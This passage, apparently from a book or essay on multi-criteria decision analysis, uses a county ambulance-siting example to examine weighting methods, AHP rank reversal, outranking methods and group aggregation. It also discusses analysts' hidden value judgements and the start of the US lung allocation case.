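### Anchors, and whether there is a true weight

The trade-off method has a weakness of its own. Sun and colleagues asked people to compare apartments by rent, commute and distance to the shops, and analysed answers from 336 of them. In one version, participants improved their most important attribute from its worst level until the gain matched a full swing on one of the others. In the other version, they improved each of the other attributes until the gain matched a full swing on their least important one. Consistent answers would give the same weights both ways. The average weights were:

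| Version | Most important | Middle | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the most important attribute as the reference | 0.592 | 0.272 | 0.135 |
| Using the least important attribute as the reference | 0.553 | 0.331 | 0.116 |

The differences were statistically significant but modest on average. For one participant, however, the weight on the middle attribute differed by 0.66. Sun and colleagues attribute the pattern to anchoring, in which people start from the worst level and don't move far enough from it.

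They recommend combining both sets of answers, which gave average weights of 0.581, 0.299 and 0.116. This is sensible, but the result is weaker evidence that combining them fixes the problem than they suggest. The combined method looks for a compromise between the two sets, so its weights would tend to fall between them whatever caused the difference.

Swing weighting has a similar problem. Sun and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which it gave too much weight to less important attributes and too little to more important ones. In the county, that would make 60 too high. The council should therefore ask whether the true figure could be below 39, where A becomes the best option, before considering the upper limit of 146.

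There may be no true weight to find. The earlier experiments used an estimation task with known weights, but nobody knows how much a particular person values a shorter commute, so researchers usually look for inconsistency between answers instead of distance from the truth. Sun and colleagues also cite work suggesting that people often construct their preferences while answering the questions. If so, a council with no settled view about B and D will still produce a number when a facilitator presses for one, and that number reflects a decision made in the meeting. The decision can be a good one, but the council should present it as a decision, give the range of weights over which B still wins, and not claim that the method measured an existing preference.

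### What the UK Treasury allows

*The Green Book 2026* (2026), the Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, allows MCDA with swing weighting for complex technical trade-offs if an expert facilitator helps. It recommends against simple "weighting and scoring", which it says lacks an objective basis and can reduce transparency. It is right to distinguish the two methods, but swing weighting is not more objective, since a swing weight is as much a value judgement as an importance score is. Swing weighting is better because whoever sets a weight has to answer a definite question, so other people can check what the judgement implies.

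The Green Book also restricts MCDA to an early stage, when officials cut a long list of options to about five. To choose from the shortlist, they must use cost-benefit analysis, which puts a price on the benefits, or cost-effectiveness analysis, which prices only the costs and is meant for cases where the main benefits have no price.

A county that followed these rules would still need a trade-off rate. If an analyst prices both a life saved and a percentage point of coverage, dividing the first price by the second gives the number of points that a life is worth. If coverage has no price, cost-effectiveness analysis doesn't help much. All the plans have the same number of stations, so if the stations cost about the same, the plans differ only in their benefits.

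## Pairwise comparison, outranking and group weights

Setting a swing weight means comparing 60 lives with 70 points of rural coverage, and many people would rather answer an easier question. In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), they judge how many times more important one objective is than another. In outranking methods, they identify the objectives on which a plan does better than another and check whether it has an unacceptable weakness. Both can produce a ranking or shortlist without anyone saying how much coverage a life is worth, but the result still depends on a trade-off and can change when a plan is added or removed.

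### Weights from paired comparisons

The mathematician Thomas Saaty developed the AHP in the 1970s. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (Mazurek and Calvo, 2025) describes it as one of the most widely used methods in the field, with applications from agriculture to space engineering. The organisation that allocates donor lungs in the United States has also used it.

Suppose the council has three objectives: lives saved, rural coverage and a short wait for the most remote households. A facilitator asks it to compare them two at a time, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (absolutely more important). The council says that lives are "weakly" more important than coverage, which counts as 3, and that coverage is weakly more important than the wait, which also counts as 3. It says that lives are "essentially" more important than the wait, which counts as 5. The opposite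 comparisons get the reciprocals:

| | Lives | Coverage | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Coverage | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| Wait | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 |

The first two answers imply that lives are 3 × 3 = 9 times as important as the wait, but the council said 5, so no set of weights matches all three answers. Saaty's compromise is the principal eigenvector of this matrix *M*, which is the set of weights *w* that satisfies *Mw* = λ*w* for the largest possible λ. With three objectives there is a shortcut:

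1. Multiply the numbers in each row, which gives 15, 1 and 1/15.
2. Take the cube roots, 2.47, 1 and 0.41.
3. Divide each by their total. The weights are 0.64 for lives, 0.26 for coverage and 0.10 for the wait.

Here λ is about 3.04. Perfectly consistent answers would give exactly 3, the number of objectives. Dividing the excess by 2, one less than the number of objectives, gives 0.019. Saaty compares this with 0.58, the average for random matrices of the same size. The *consistency ratio* is 0.019/0.58, or about 0.03, and Saaty accepts anything below 0.10.

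A low ratio shows only that the answers are consistent with one another. If the council gave the opposite answer to every question, the ratio would still be 0.03, but the wait would get the weight of 0.64.

Holder (1990), in *Some Comments on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, blames part of the inconsistency on the scale. If "weakly more important" means 3 times as important, and A is weakly more important than B, and B than C, then A has to be "absolutely more important" than C, which isn't how people use the words. Holder suggests a scale on which "weakly" stands for *a*² and "essentially" for *a*⁴, with the decision-maker choosing *a*. The council's answers would then be perfectly consistent, but the weights would depend on *a*. Lives would get 0.69 if "weakly" means 3 times and 0.57 if it means twice.

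Saaty tested the scale on physical quantities. In one experiment, children standing beside a floodlight compared the brightness of four identical chairs at different distances, and the resulting weights closely matched the inverse squares of the distances. Holder replies that the light had to travel to the chairs and back, so the brightness should have fallen much faster than the inverse square. On this view, the experiment shows little more than that the children ranked the chairs correctly.

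Mazurek and Calvo found a case where changing the number assigned to "more important" changes the ranking. NASA asked astronauts to compare 20 features of a planned space station near the Moon, two at a time. The astronauts marked only which feature was more important, and NASA scored every such mark as 2, as specified in its manual. When Mazurek and Calvo used 6 instead of 2 for six of the features, a room table moved ahead of trash removal, even though the astronauts' preferences were the same.

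The order switches between 3 and 4. The consistency ratio is already about 0.2 at 3, so Saaty's test would have rejected the answers before the order switched. With the shortcut above, which takes the geometric mean of each row, the two features tie at every value. The shortcut always matches the eigenvector for three items but can differ for six. Mazurek and Calvo proved that strengthening all the preferences equally never changes the order under the geometric mean. Saaty rejects the geometric mean for inconsistent answers because it leaves out indirect comparisons, such as the ratio of lives to the wait implied by comparing each with coverage.

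### How a copy can change the winner

Asking which objective is more important without mentioning amounts causes the same trouble here as it did for the family buying a car. *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP* (Schoner, 1991) describes one house where location is worth four times as much as size and another where size is worth two and a half times as much as location.

The original AHP also scores each option as a share of the total for all the options, so the scale depends on which options are listed. Suppose the council returns to its two original objectives and gives them equal weights. The four plans' lives add up to 300 and their coverage to 220 points. Each life therefore gets 1/300 of the weight on lives and each point gets 1/220 of the weight on coverage, so a life counts as much as 0.73 points. D comes first with 0.271, ahead of B with 0.264.

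An official then finds a different set of sites with exactly the same result as D. Adding this option raises the totals to 340 lives and 310 points, so a life is now worth 0.91 points. B still overtakes D once a life is worth more than 0.8 points, so B now comes first, with 0.213 to D's 0.204.

Valerie Belton and Tony Gear published the first example of this *rank reversal* in 1983. Peng, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Discussion for the Belton-Gear Normalization of Analytic Hierarchy Process*, reproduce a version with three equally weighted criteria:

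| Option | Scores | Total with three options | Total after adding the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 9, 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Q | 9, 1, 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| R | 1, 1, 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Copy of Q | 9, 1, 9 | – | 0.29 |

Q leads until someone adds a copy of it, and then P leads. Peng and colleagues object that the 1–9 scale doesn't allow a ratio of 9 to 8. Rounding that ratio to 1 makes P and Q tie on the third criterion and overall, so adding the copy doesn't strictly reverse their order. This defence is weak because the copy still puts P ahead, and the order reverses fully under another rounding in the same paper.

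Adding an option can change the ranking even if the new option isn't a copy of an existing one. Schoner starts with two tied options and adds a third that one of them dominates. The option that dominates the third then ranks below the one it had tied with.

Saaty replies that rank should sometimes change. Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, give the example of a woman choosing between two hats in a small town's only shop. She leans towards one, but when the clerk finds a copy of it, she may buy the other hat to avoid meeting someone wearing the same one. For choices where uniqueness matters, they recommend the original "distributive" version. For others, they recommend the "ideal" version, which gives the best option on each criterion a score of 1 and scores the rest relative to it.

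The woman is being reasonable, but the AHP would reverse the ranking whether or not she cared about being unique. Schoner argues that if scarcity matters, it should be a separate criterion. He imagines preferring tennis to golf, then discovering hiking and rating it exactly the same as tennis. The AHP may now rank golf first, so he spends the summer playing golf even though he prefers both tennis and hiking to it.

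Schoner accepts reversals that come from new information. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders steak because the cook may not be skilled enough to prepare salmon well. When the waiter mentions frogs' legs, the diner decides that the cook must be skilled and switches to salmon. If the frogs' legs then run out, the diner will still want salmon. In the county, the second version of D gives the council no new information about B or D, and the council will build only one plan, so the reversal can't be justified in this way.

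The ideal version solves the problem of copies, but removing an option can still reverse a ranking. Holder re-examined a published study on choosing a computer operating system for British Airways. The study had set the best score on each criterion to 1, and DB2 came out slightly ahead of TPF. When Holder removed the third candidate and rescaled the scores, TPF led by 0.68 to 0.62. Saaty and colleagues avoid such reversals when options are added by keeping the original best scores as the standard, so a new option can score above 1.

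Wedley and Wijnmalen (2004), in *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals*, trace such reversals to changing the unit of measurement without adjusting the weights to match. After the new plan arrives, the council could keep dividing by 300 and 220, or it could divide by the new totals and change the weights in proportion, to 0.45 for lives and 0.55 for coverage. Either way, a life is still worth 0.73 points and D stays ahead of B.

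These repairs work, but they tie the weights to particular amounts, so the weights are no longer abstract measures of importance and are much the same as swing weights. Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, calls the unrepaired method's rankings arbitrary. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* is milder, holding that reversal doesn't by itself invalidate the method but makes it necessary to identify where the method is suitable. Choosing one set of ambulance stations doesn't look like a suitable use.

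### Outranking and vetoes

Swing weighting and the AHP both let a large enough gain on one objective make up for any loss on another. Someone who thinks that some losses are too large for that may prefer an outranking method. The French researcher Bernard Roy developed the first, ELECTRE, in the 1960s. It compares plans in pairs:

- **Concordance** is the total weight of the objectives on which plan *x* is at least as good as plan *y*.
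- **Discordance** is how far *x* falls short of *y* on the other objectives.
- A **veto** threshold is a shortfall so large that it blocks *x* whatever its other merits.

In a simple version, *x* outranks *y* if its concordance reaches a chosen threshold and none of its shortfalls reaches the veto.

Suppose the council gives lives a weight of 0.625 and coverage 0.375. It sets the concordance threshold at 0.6 and the veto at a loss of 35 points of coverage. B saves more lives than D, so its concordance is 0.625, which is enough. But B's coverage is 40 points lower, so the veto blocks it. D is ahead only on coverage, and 0.375 is not enough. Neither outranks the other, and ELECTRE classifies them as incomparable. (This follows from the thresholds, and doesn't show that the council's own preference between them is incomplete.)

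The weights work more like votes than exchange rates. B's lead in lives would count for 0.625 whether it was 50 lives or one. The council therefore has no reason to use its swing weights here, and these numbers are only an illustration.

A outranks B, B outranks C, and C outranks D, but A doesn't outrank C, because the loss of coverage is 40 points. The original ELECTRE shortlists a *kernel*, a set of plans that don't outrank one another but include at least one that outranks each plan left out. The kernel here is A and C. B drops out because A outranks it, and C stays because the only plan that outranks it, B, is not in the kernel.

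That is a strange shortlist, and it depends heavily on the veto:

| Veto at a coverage loss of | Kernel |
|---|---|
| 30 points | A, B and D |
| 35 points | A and C |
| 45 points | A and D |

The kernel also depends on which plans are available. With the veto at 35 points, dropping A changes the kernel from A and C to B and D, which brings back both plans the council had rejected and removes C, which it had kept. The veto is easy to explain to the public, since it amounts to a promise that no gain in lives will justify losing 35 points of coverage, but the rest of the procedure is much harder to explain.

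PROMETHEE, which Jean-Pierre Brans introduced in 1982, takes account of the size of a lead. For each objective, the decision-maker chooses how strongly a lead of a given size counts, from 0 to 1. Suppose that on either objective, a lead of 30 or more counts fully and smaller leads count in proportion. B leads A by 30 points of coverage, which counts fully, so B's support against A is 0.375. A leads B by 10 lives, which counts for a third, so A's support against B is a third of 0.625, or 0.21. Averaging these figures over a plan's three rivals gives its positive flow (support for it) and its negative flow (support for its rivals):

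| Plan | Positive flow | Negative flow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.38 | 0.47 | −0.10 |
| D | 0.38 | 0.63 | −0.25 |

PROMETHEE I ranks one plan above another only if neither of its flows is worse and at least one is better. A has the higher positive flow and B has the lower negative flow, so they are incomparable. Both rank above C and D. PROMETHEE II ranks plans by positive flow minus negative flow, which puts B first. If every lead counted fully, however small, A would be first.

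### When methods disagree

With the same scores and the same two weights, a weighted sum of the rescaled scores picks B, ELECTRE leaves A and C, and PROMETHEE I leaves A and B. Wang and Triantaphyllou (2008) note that different methods often give different answers to the same problem. In 1989, Triantaphyllou and Mann used several methods to decide which of them was best, and found that each one picked a method other than itself.

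Saaty and colleagues, on the other hand, report that the two versions of the AHP and utility functions give the same ranking surprisingly often, except when there are copies. These findings need not conflict, because those methods all add up weighted scores and so tend to agree with each other more than with a method that uses vetoes. For the same reason, getting B from three additive methods is not much better than getting it from one.

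Reversals also occur outside the AHP, in ELECTRE, PROMETHEE and simple weighted sums that rescale scores to fit the list of options. Mazurek and Calvo conclude that reversals are a structural property of many methods and not necessarily a flaw, and that analysts need to know which kinds can occur and when to treat them as errors. That seems right, but before the council can decide which method to trust, it has to decide whether the size of a lead matters and whether any loss is too large to make up for. These are questions about the ambulance service, so an analyst who answers them by choosing software has made part of the council's decision.

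### Averaging a divided council

So far the council has had one set of weights. Suppose instead that half its members value a life at 5 points of coverage and half at 0.5:

| Plan | Total at 5 points per life | Total at 0.5 points per life |
|---|---|---|
| A | 520 | 70 |
| B | 500 | 95 |
| C | 410 | 95 |
| D | 290 | 110 |

The first half wants A and the second wants D. A simple way to combine their views is to turn each member's rate into weights that add up to 1 and average them. The weight on lives is 5/6 for the first half and 1/3 for the second, so the average is 7/12. This makes a life worth 1.4 points, and B wins, although it is nobody's first choice.

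B is a fair compromise in this case. If the two halves tossed a coin between A and D, the first half would get 405 on average and the second 90. With B they get 500 and 95, so every member who judges lotteries by their averages prefers B to the coin toss. This argument doesn't depend on comparing one half's totals with the other's.

Averaging the weights led to a plan that both halves can accept only because B was on the list. If B turned out to be impossible to build, C would still beat the coin toss for both halves, with 410 and 95. But at 1.4 points per life, A totals 160 and C 158, so A would win under the averaged weights, even though it is the second half's worst plan.

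The result can also depend on what the facilitator averages. If the first half valued a life at 7 points, averaging the two rates would give 3.75 points, and A would win. Averaging the normalised weights would give 1.5 points, and B would win. Saaty and colleagues use the geometric mean of the members' judgements, which they describe as the only way to combine them under fairly general conditions. That would give 1.9 points, and B would also win.

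### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that appears to justify adding up the members' values. It has three conditions:

1. Each member ranks lotteries by expected utility, a number for each outcome averaged over the probabilities.
2. The group does too.
3. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group, and if every member prefers one of them, so does the group.

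The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant, with weights that need not be negative. By condition 3, the group's utility depends only on the members' expected utilities. A fifty-fifty lottery puts each member's expected utility halfway between its values for the two outcomes, and it must do the same for the group's. Only a weighted sum plus a constant meets the corresponding requirement for all probabilities.

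The theorem doesn't fix the weights. Multiplying every total in the second half's column by ten changes none of that half's preferences, even between lotteries, but gives it ten times the influence on the sum. One way to set the scales is to make each member's weights add up to 1, and another is to give each member's worst plan 0 and best plan 1. If B is unavailable, the first method leads to A and the second to C. Harsanyi's conditions allow both methods, and choosing between them means deciding how one person's gain compares with another's loss.

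If the members judge lotteries by average lives and coverage, the group may value a life at anything from 0.5 to 5 points, depending on the weights. With all four plans available, the theorem therefore rules out only C, which no weighted sum could pick anyway.

The theorem also doesn't determine who belongs to the group. The calculation gives no weight to the people in the valley unless someone includes them or a councillor happens to share their view. Condition 2 is also open to dispute, because a group may prefer tossing a coin between A and D to choosing either outright, for the sake of fairness, as with Alice, Bob and the sweet.

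### Asking before, during or after the search

*What Lies beyond the Pareto Front*, a survey of decision-support methods by Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023), distinguishes three options for when to ask for preferences.

If the council states its preferences *before* the search, the computer can combine the objectives into a single score and return one plan. This takes little of the council's time, but the council has to say what a life is worth before it knows what is possible. Osika and colleagues point out that stating preferences in advance becomes harder as problems become more complex, and that people often work out their preferences only when they have to choose. A council that valued a life at 1.9 points would get B, and might never learn that A scored almost as well.

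Asking *during* the search divides the work into small steps. The computer shows the council B, the council asks for more coverage, and the computer offers C, which provides it but saves 20 fewer lives. The council can then carry on or go back. Researchers have used this approach for managing Finnish forests. Each question is concrete, but the council has to stay involved throughout, and it may settle for a decent plan near where it started without seeing the other options.

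If the council waits until *after* the search to choose, it can see the whole frontier and needn't state any weights. With four plans, that is clearly the best approach. But with five objectives there may be hundreds of options, and Osika and colleagues warn that even three or four objectives can be overwhelming. In one of their examples, the options are plans for monthly water releases over 20 years from four Nile reservoirs in Ethiopia, Sudan and Egypt. Charts of such options quickly become cluttered, so analysts group similar options or look for simple rules that separate good ones from bad.

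There is little evidence about which kind of help works. Osika and colleagues found few systematic studies of who the decision-makers are, what support they need and at what stage. Much of the research relies on the researchers' assumptions or, at best, on anecdotes. One exception is a 2022 experiment by Dy and colleagues, which measured how quickly and accurately people made decisions with four common types of chart. It found a limit to how many dimensions people can consider at once.

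Most of the charts are meant for researchers and engineers. Osika and colleagues define decision-makers as the people responsible for choosing which solution to carry out, and count city councils among them. This definition is closer to the county's situation than DESDEO's, which requires expertise. But they consider it largely an open question how to help a council without training in optimisation.

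## Value judgements made before the frontier is drawn

Even when a council waits for the complete frontier before choosing a plan, its analysts make some of the value judgements. They decide which objectives to count, how to measure them, which plans to look for and which to show. Each of these decisions can put a plan on the shortlist or take one off it, so the analysts do more than report what is possible.

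### Which objectives count

Suppose the planners add the town's average ambulance wait as a third objective. If the wait is 9 minutes under C and 8 under E, C no longer dominates E. No other plan dominated E, so it joins the shortlist. A wait of 8 minutes 54 seconds under E would also be enough, since dominance doesn't depend on the size of a difference.

Whether to count the town's wait as a separate objective is a value judgement. As with rural coverage, it makes sense only if the wait matters for some reason besides saving lives. Counting it separately also favours the town. Suppose A has the shortest wait in the town and D the longest. With two objectives and equal weights on the rescaled scores, A and D tied at 1.00. Adding the town's wait as a third objective with the same weight raises A to 2.00 and leaves D at 1.00, although nobody decided to give the town's interests more weight.

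Leaving an objective out has a bigger effect. If the planners had never listed rural coverage, A would beat every other plan and the frontier would contain only A. Omitting an objective has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, but nobody has to justify it. In *Improving Quality of Service in EMS Systems by Reducing Disparities* (2011), the dissertation behind *Improving emergency service in rural areas*, Chanta applied the traditional single objective, covering as much demand as possible, to a semi-rural county. The best solutions left most of the rural zones uncovered.

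### How to measure them

The county counts rural residents whom an ambulance can reach within 30 minutes. It could have chosen 20:

| Plan | Lives saved per year | Reached within 30 minutes (%) | Reached within 20 minutes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 90 | 50 | 35 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 30 |
| D | 40 | 90 | 60 |
| E | 60 | 55 | 40 |

With the 20-minute limit, B dominates C and nothing dominates E, so C leaves the frontier and E joins it, even though the plans are the same. This could happen if C's station at the crossroads reaches many villages in just under 30 minutes, while E's station in the valley reaches fewer people but sooner.

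Limits used in practice contain similar judgements. According to Chanta, the most widely used standard for towns is to reach 90% of calls within 8 minutes 59 seconds, while the rural equivalent allows 14 minutes 59 seconds. A 12-minute wait therefore misses the limit in a town but meets it in the countryside. The looser rural limit may be realistic, but it builds a lower expectation for rural patients into the score.

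Chanta also found that no measure of fairness in ambulance services is universally accepted, and that the three she tried gave different sets of non-dominated solutions. Counting uncovered rural zones gave decision-makers more options. Minimising the longest distance from an uncovered zone to an open station gave solutions with a shorter average distance. In a later model, she replaced distance with the estimated probability that a patient survives, and the resulting plans saved more lives.

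A measure can work against its own purpose. Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017), in *Rival framings*, studied the four largest reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin, which provide hydropower and irrigation and protect Hanoi from floods. They wrote four versions of the problem, with different formulas for the objectives. Minimising expected flood damage produced policies that raised the risk of a catastrophic flood in favour of hydropower. Expected damage is an average, so it can fall even when the worst case gets worse. Formulas based on the worst case weren't a good substitute, because they were unstable and represented the trade-offs poorly.

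The analyst also has to decide whether more of a quantity is better. *Preference-Based Optimisation for Integrated Design and Group Decision-Making* (2026) points out that stakeholders may want opposite things from the same quantity, and that many people want an amount somewhere between the most and the least. *Ordering Is Not Deciding* (2026) examines problems with two measured quantities, each of which the analyst can maximise or minimise, so there are four possible frontiers. In some of these problems, the option that best satisfied the stakeholders' combined preferences was on none of the four. An analyst can fix this by measuring closeness to an ideal level instead, but someone then has to choose that level.

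### Trade-offs that come from the measure

A poor measure can create a conflict between two scores even when the things people care about don't conflict. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, makes this argument about machine learning, where programs learn from past cases to predict, for example, which patients need extra care. Researchers often draw a frontier between a model's accuracy and its fairness, which they define as some kind of statistical equality between groups. Requiring this equality restricts the choice of models, so it can't raise the highest accuracy available. The requirement might not lower that accuracy either, since many different models often perform about equally well. Fazelpour gives three considerations against treating this frontier as proof that society must sacrifice accuracy to get fairness.

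One value judgement concerns validity. Designers score a model against whatever they can record, which may not be what they want to know. In a well-known healthcare case, the designers wanted to predict patients' needs but used spending on their care as a stand-in, which was an especially unreliable guide to need for Black patients. A model that predicts spending slightly less accurately could be fairer and predict need more accurately.

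Another value judgement is whether to evaluate a model alone or as part of the system that uses it. Models often advise a person who makes the decision. A doctor may decide better with a less accurate model if its mistakes differ from the doctor's own or its reasoning is easier to follow. Similarly, components that are each fair can form an unfair system.

The last is dynamics, or how effects develop over time. In very homogeneous teams, a move towards equal representation can lower performance at first, but further moves can raise it once the team is more diverse. Conversely, if a bank equalises approval rates by lending to people who can't repay, the defaults damage the borrowers' credit records and may widen the original gap.

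The validity problem could easily arise in the county. Suppose the planners use records of past emergency calls to estimate how many lives each option would save. If rural families often drive patients to hospital because ambulances are slow, the records understate rural emergencies. Correcting for this might raise B's figure from 90 lives to 101 and leave A's at 100. B would then dominate A, and the council would no longer face a trade-off between them.

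This is a convincing argument for checking the measures before debating the trade-off. It doesn't show that real conflicts are rare, and Fazelpour accepts that they remain and that a wider view reveals new ones. Even with corrected records, one ambulance can't wait in two places, and consulting more people may improve a decision but also delays it.

Measures may also become standard without anyone examining them. In *Valuation Pipelines in AI* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Ricky Mouser argues that researchers often copy fairness metrics from popular papers, so the choice of metric settles moral trade-offs in advance for "(essentially) socially random reasons". He gives no figures for how often this happens, but a county could plausibly use 30 minutes because the neighbouring county does.

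### Irish constituencies

Campion, Fenlon and colleagues (2026) had to make several of these judgements at once in *Constituency Optimisation Through Hamiltonian Representation Of Mandates (COTHROM)*. Ireland must redraw the constituencies for its lower house at least every 12 years. The law requires equal representation "so far as it is practicable" and requires the independent Electoral Commission to avoid breaching county boundaries "as far as practicable", but it doesn't rank the two requirements.

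The researchers turned each requirement into a penalty, added the penalties with weights, and used a randomised search to find plans with low totals. They then varied the weights to trace a frontier between equal representation and compact shape for County Cork, which has 20 seats in five constituencies. Their program found plans that beat the Commission's 2023 boundaries on both objectives. But the Commission also considers factors the model omits, such as rivers, mountains and what communities say in public consultations. So its plan, like E, is dominated only on the objectives that somebody listed.

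Campion and colleagues don't name a best plan, because they consider it premature without a legal basis for their penalty formula. The formula raises the penalty in proportion to the departure from the ideal, and they expect other formulas to change the frontier's shape. They avoided squaring the penalties because they thought this would mean interpreting the constitution. They are right not to name an optimum, but a proportional penalty is an interpretation too. It treats two constituencies that are each 5% off as being as bad as one that is 10% off and one that is perfect.

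Even the basic terms are open to interpretation. The Commission's formula treats a constituency with 10% too many people per seat and one with 10% too few as equally far from the national average. But residents of the first have 9% less representation than average, and residents of the second have 11% more. The law also doesn't define a breach of a county boundary. The researchers' program counts the districts outside a constituency's main county, so if a constituency combines Longford and Westmeath, all of Longford counts as a breach, but the Commission's list of six breached counties in 2023 doesn't include Longford.

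### Which options the search finds

A search can find only the plans that its building blocks allow. The Irish program assembles constituencies from 3,420 small districts and never splits one. Parliament has split some, including several along the M50 motorway in a 2017 Act. Campion and colleagues describe these cases as rare and easy to list, so the rule against splitting districts probably does little harm.

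It could be larger in the county, where the planners considered only fixed stations. If parking some ambulances at the roadside would give (95, 65), the sixth plan imagined earlier, the council would be debating plans that nobody should build.

Choosing a search method also involves a value judgement. Champion (2025), in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, compares "biased" searches, which build in priorities as weights or limits, with "unbiased" ones, which improve all the objectives together and keep every solution that no other dominates. A biased search in this sense needn't be unfair. She argues that both reliably find Pareto-optimal solutions, so the choice between them has to rest on values other than Pareto optimality.

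Her main evidence is a 2022 comparison by Liu and Vicente, in which models predicted salaries while limiting disparities by gender or race. For gender, the unbiased search found better solutions along part of the frontier. For race, the biased one did. Champion then discusses three values that could justify a choice:

- **Precision:** unbiased searches usually give a denser frontier, so a decision-maker can choose a trade-off more exactly.
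- **Efficiency:** biased searches are faster at finding one solution, and unbiased ones at mapping the whole frontier.
- **Adaptability:** unbiased searches can update the frontier as new data arrive, without starting again.

These are mostly practical virtues, and a preference for speed is hardly a moral position, but the choice of method can still affect who gets an ambulance. A planner in a hurry might run one weighted sum and report B, or try many weights and still never find C. The salary comparison is also a reason for some caution about "reliably", since each method returned dominated solutions in some part of the frontier. A decision-maker who preferred that part would have got a worse model than was available.

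### Which options the council sees

If the official who prepares the council's papers wants C, they could help it by leaving E on the list as a decoy, since C is the only plan that dominates E.

In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that people choosing between two products were more likely to pick one of them when the list also included a third product that it dominated and the other did not. Later experiments, including a 2014 set by Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin, found that the effect often disappears when people see pictures or try the products. The effect is more reliable when people compare numbers in a table, as the council would.

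The official could also influence the choice using only non-dominated plans. In 1989, Itamar Simonson found in experiments that an option tends to gain support when it is in the middle of the range on offer. If the official lists B, C and D instead of A, B and C, the middle option changes from B to C, so C would probably gain support. These experiments mostly involved individual consumers, so the effect on a council that debates for months may be smaller.

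Leaving a plan out can steer even a council that is immune to such effects, because nobody can vote for D if it isn't in the papers. *Towards Selection as Power* (De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) uses the term "selection power" for control over which options people see and how they see them, and points out that this control can decide outcomes even when someone else has the final say. An official can exercise it without meaning to. Someone has to shorten a long frontier, and even a principled rule can leave out a strong candidate, as the uniformity rule that Boehmer and Wittmann tested would leave out B.

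### Disclosing and testing the early choices

Analysts can reply that they don't need to be neutral if they are open. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued in 2018 that algorithms can make trade-offs more visible than human judgement does, provided that auditors can examine the outcome a model predicts, the data it uses and the objective it optimises. Campion and colleagues propose publishing their code and all their settings so that courts and the public can rerun the search. Fazelpour thinks disclosure must cover how staff use the results and how the organisation handles later changes, as well as the data and the model.

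For the county, adequate disclosure would include:

- the objectives the planners considered, including those they rejected, and why
- the definition, time limit and data source for each score, with its known gaps
- the assumptions that ruled plans out before the search, such as using only fixed stations
- the search method and its settings
- every plan that someone removed from the list, and the reason
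- who made each of these choices
- what happens to the shortlist under other reasonable choices

The last item is the most useful because it shows which choices matter. Quinn and colleagues did this by scoring the policies they had found under each version of the problem on the objectives of the other versions. In the county, A, B and D make the shortlist with either time limit, while C and E each make it with only one. Councillors who favour A, B or D need not settle the time limit until they compare the final scores, but anyone who favours C has to defend the 30-minute limit.

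This is a good reply to the claim that early value judgements make a frontier worthless. But a test can cover only the alternatives that someone thinks of, and it can't show which time limit is right. Openness can also make cooperation harder. Fazelpour notes that organisations sometimes leave a term such as "good applicant" vague so that people who disagree can still work together. Councillors who all support "fair rural service" might disagree about whether the limit should be 20 minutes or 30.

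The council should debate the limit before it sees the plans' scores. Once the scores are known, anyone can see that a 30-minute limit keeps C and a 20-minute limit removes it, and can argue for whichever limit favours the plan they prefer. Holding the debate first is difficult if the limit is fixed in software that the county has bought, and the supplier may then have made policy without anyone noticing.

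## How the United States set the weights for lung transplants

Between 2018 and 2023, the United States replaced its rules for allocating donated lungs with a weighted score. Analysts computed an approximate frontier between deaths on the waiting list and the distance that lungs travel. A volunteer committee picked a point on it, and a board approved the choice. Four years later, the board changed one of the weights against the committee's advice. The case shows that a frontier can inform a decision while leaving much of it to human judgment.

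### Circles on a map

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) oversees all organ transplants in the country. During these years a non-profit, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), ran it under a federal contract. When a donor's lungs become available, a computer ranks the compatible candidates, and staff offer the lungs to each in turn until one accepts.

The old rules for adult donors ranked candidates first by distance. They drew circles around the donor's hospital with radii of 250, 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,500 nautical miles, and everyone in an inner circle ranked above everyone further out. The rules then divided each circle into classes by age and blood type, 36 in all. Medical need mattered only within a class, where adults ranked by a "lung allocation score" from 0 to 100 that combined their expected survival with and without a transplant. A candidate 251 nautical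 miles away with a score of 90, who was probably close to death, therefore ranked below a candidate 249 nautical miles away with a score of 30.

In 2018 OPTN decided to replace such cut-offs with a points score, which it calls continuous distribution, and to start with lungs. Federal regulations require allocation to serve those most in need over as wide an area as feasible, while also making the best use of organs and placing them efficiently. They don't rank these requirements. The lung committee, whose members include transplant doctors and patients, grouped what it wanted the score to achieve under five goals:

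- **Medical urgency:** help people who would otherwise die soon, measured by expected survival over the next year without a transplant.
- **Survival after transplant:** favour people who would live longer with new lungs, measured over five years.
- **Candidate biology:** compensate people who are hard to match because of their blood type, height or antibodies.
- **Patient access:** give extra points to people under 18 and to those who once donated an organ themselves.
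- **Placement efficiency:** limit the time and cost of transporting lungs.

Each attribute is scored on a scale from 0 to 1, and a candidate's total is the weighted sum of these scores. By 2020 the committee had largely settled the attributes, but it was still working on the scales and needed weights.

### The weights implied by the old rules

Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, worked backwards from the old rankings to the weights that would best reproduce them. They used 6,466 match runs from 2018, each a ranked list of candidates for an adult donor's lungs. The lists had 402 names on average, or about 2.6 million entries in total. A regression then found the formula that made the observed rankings most likely:

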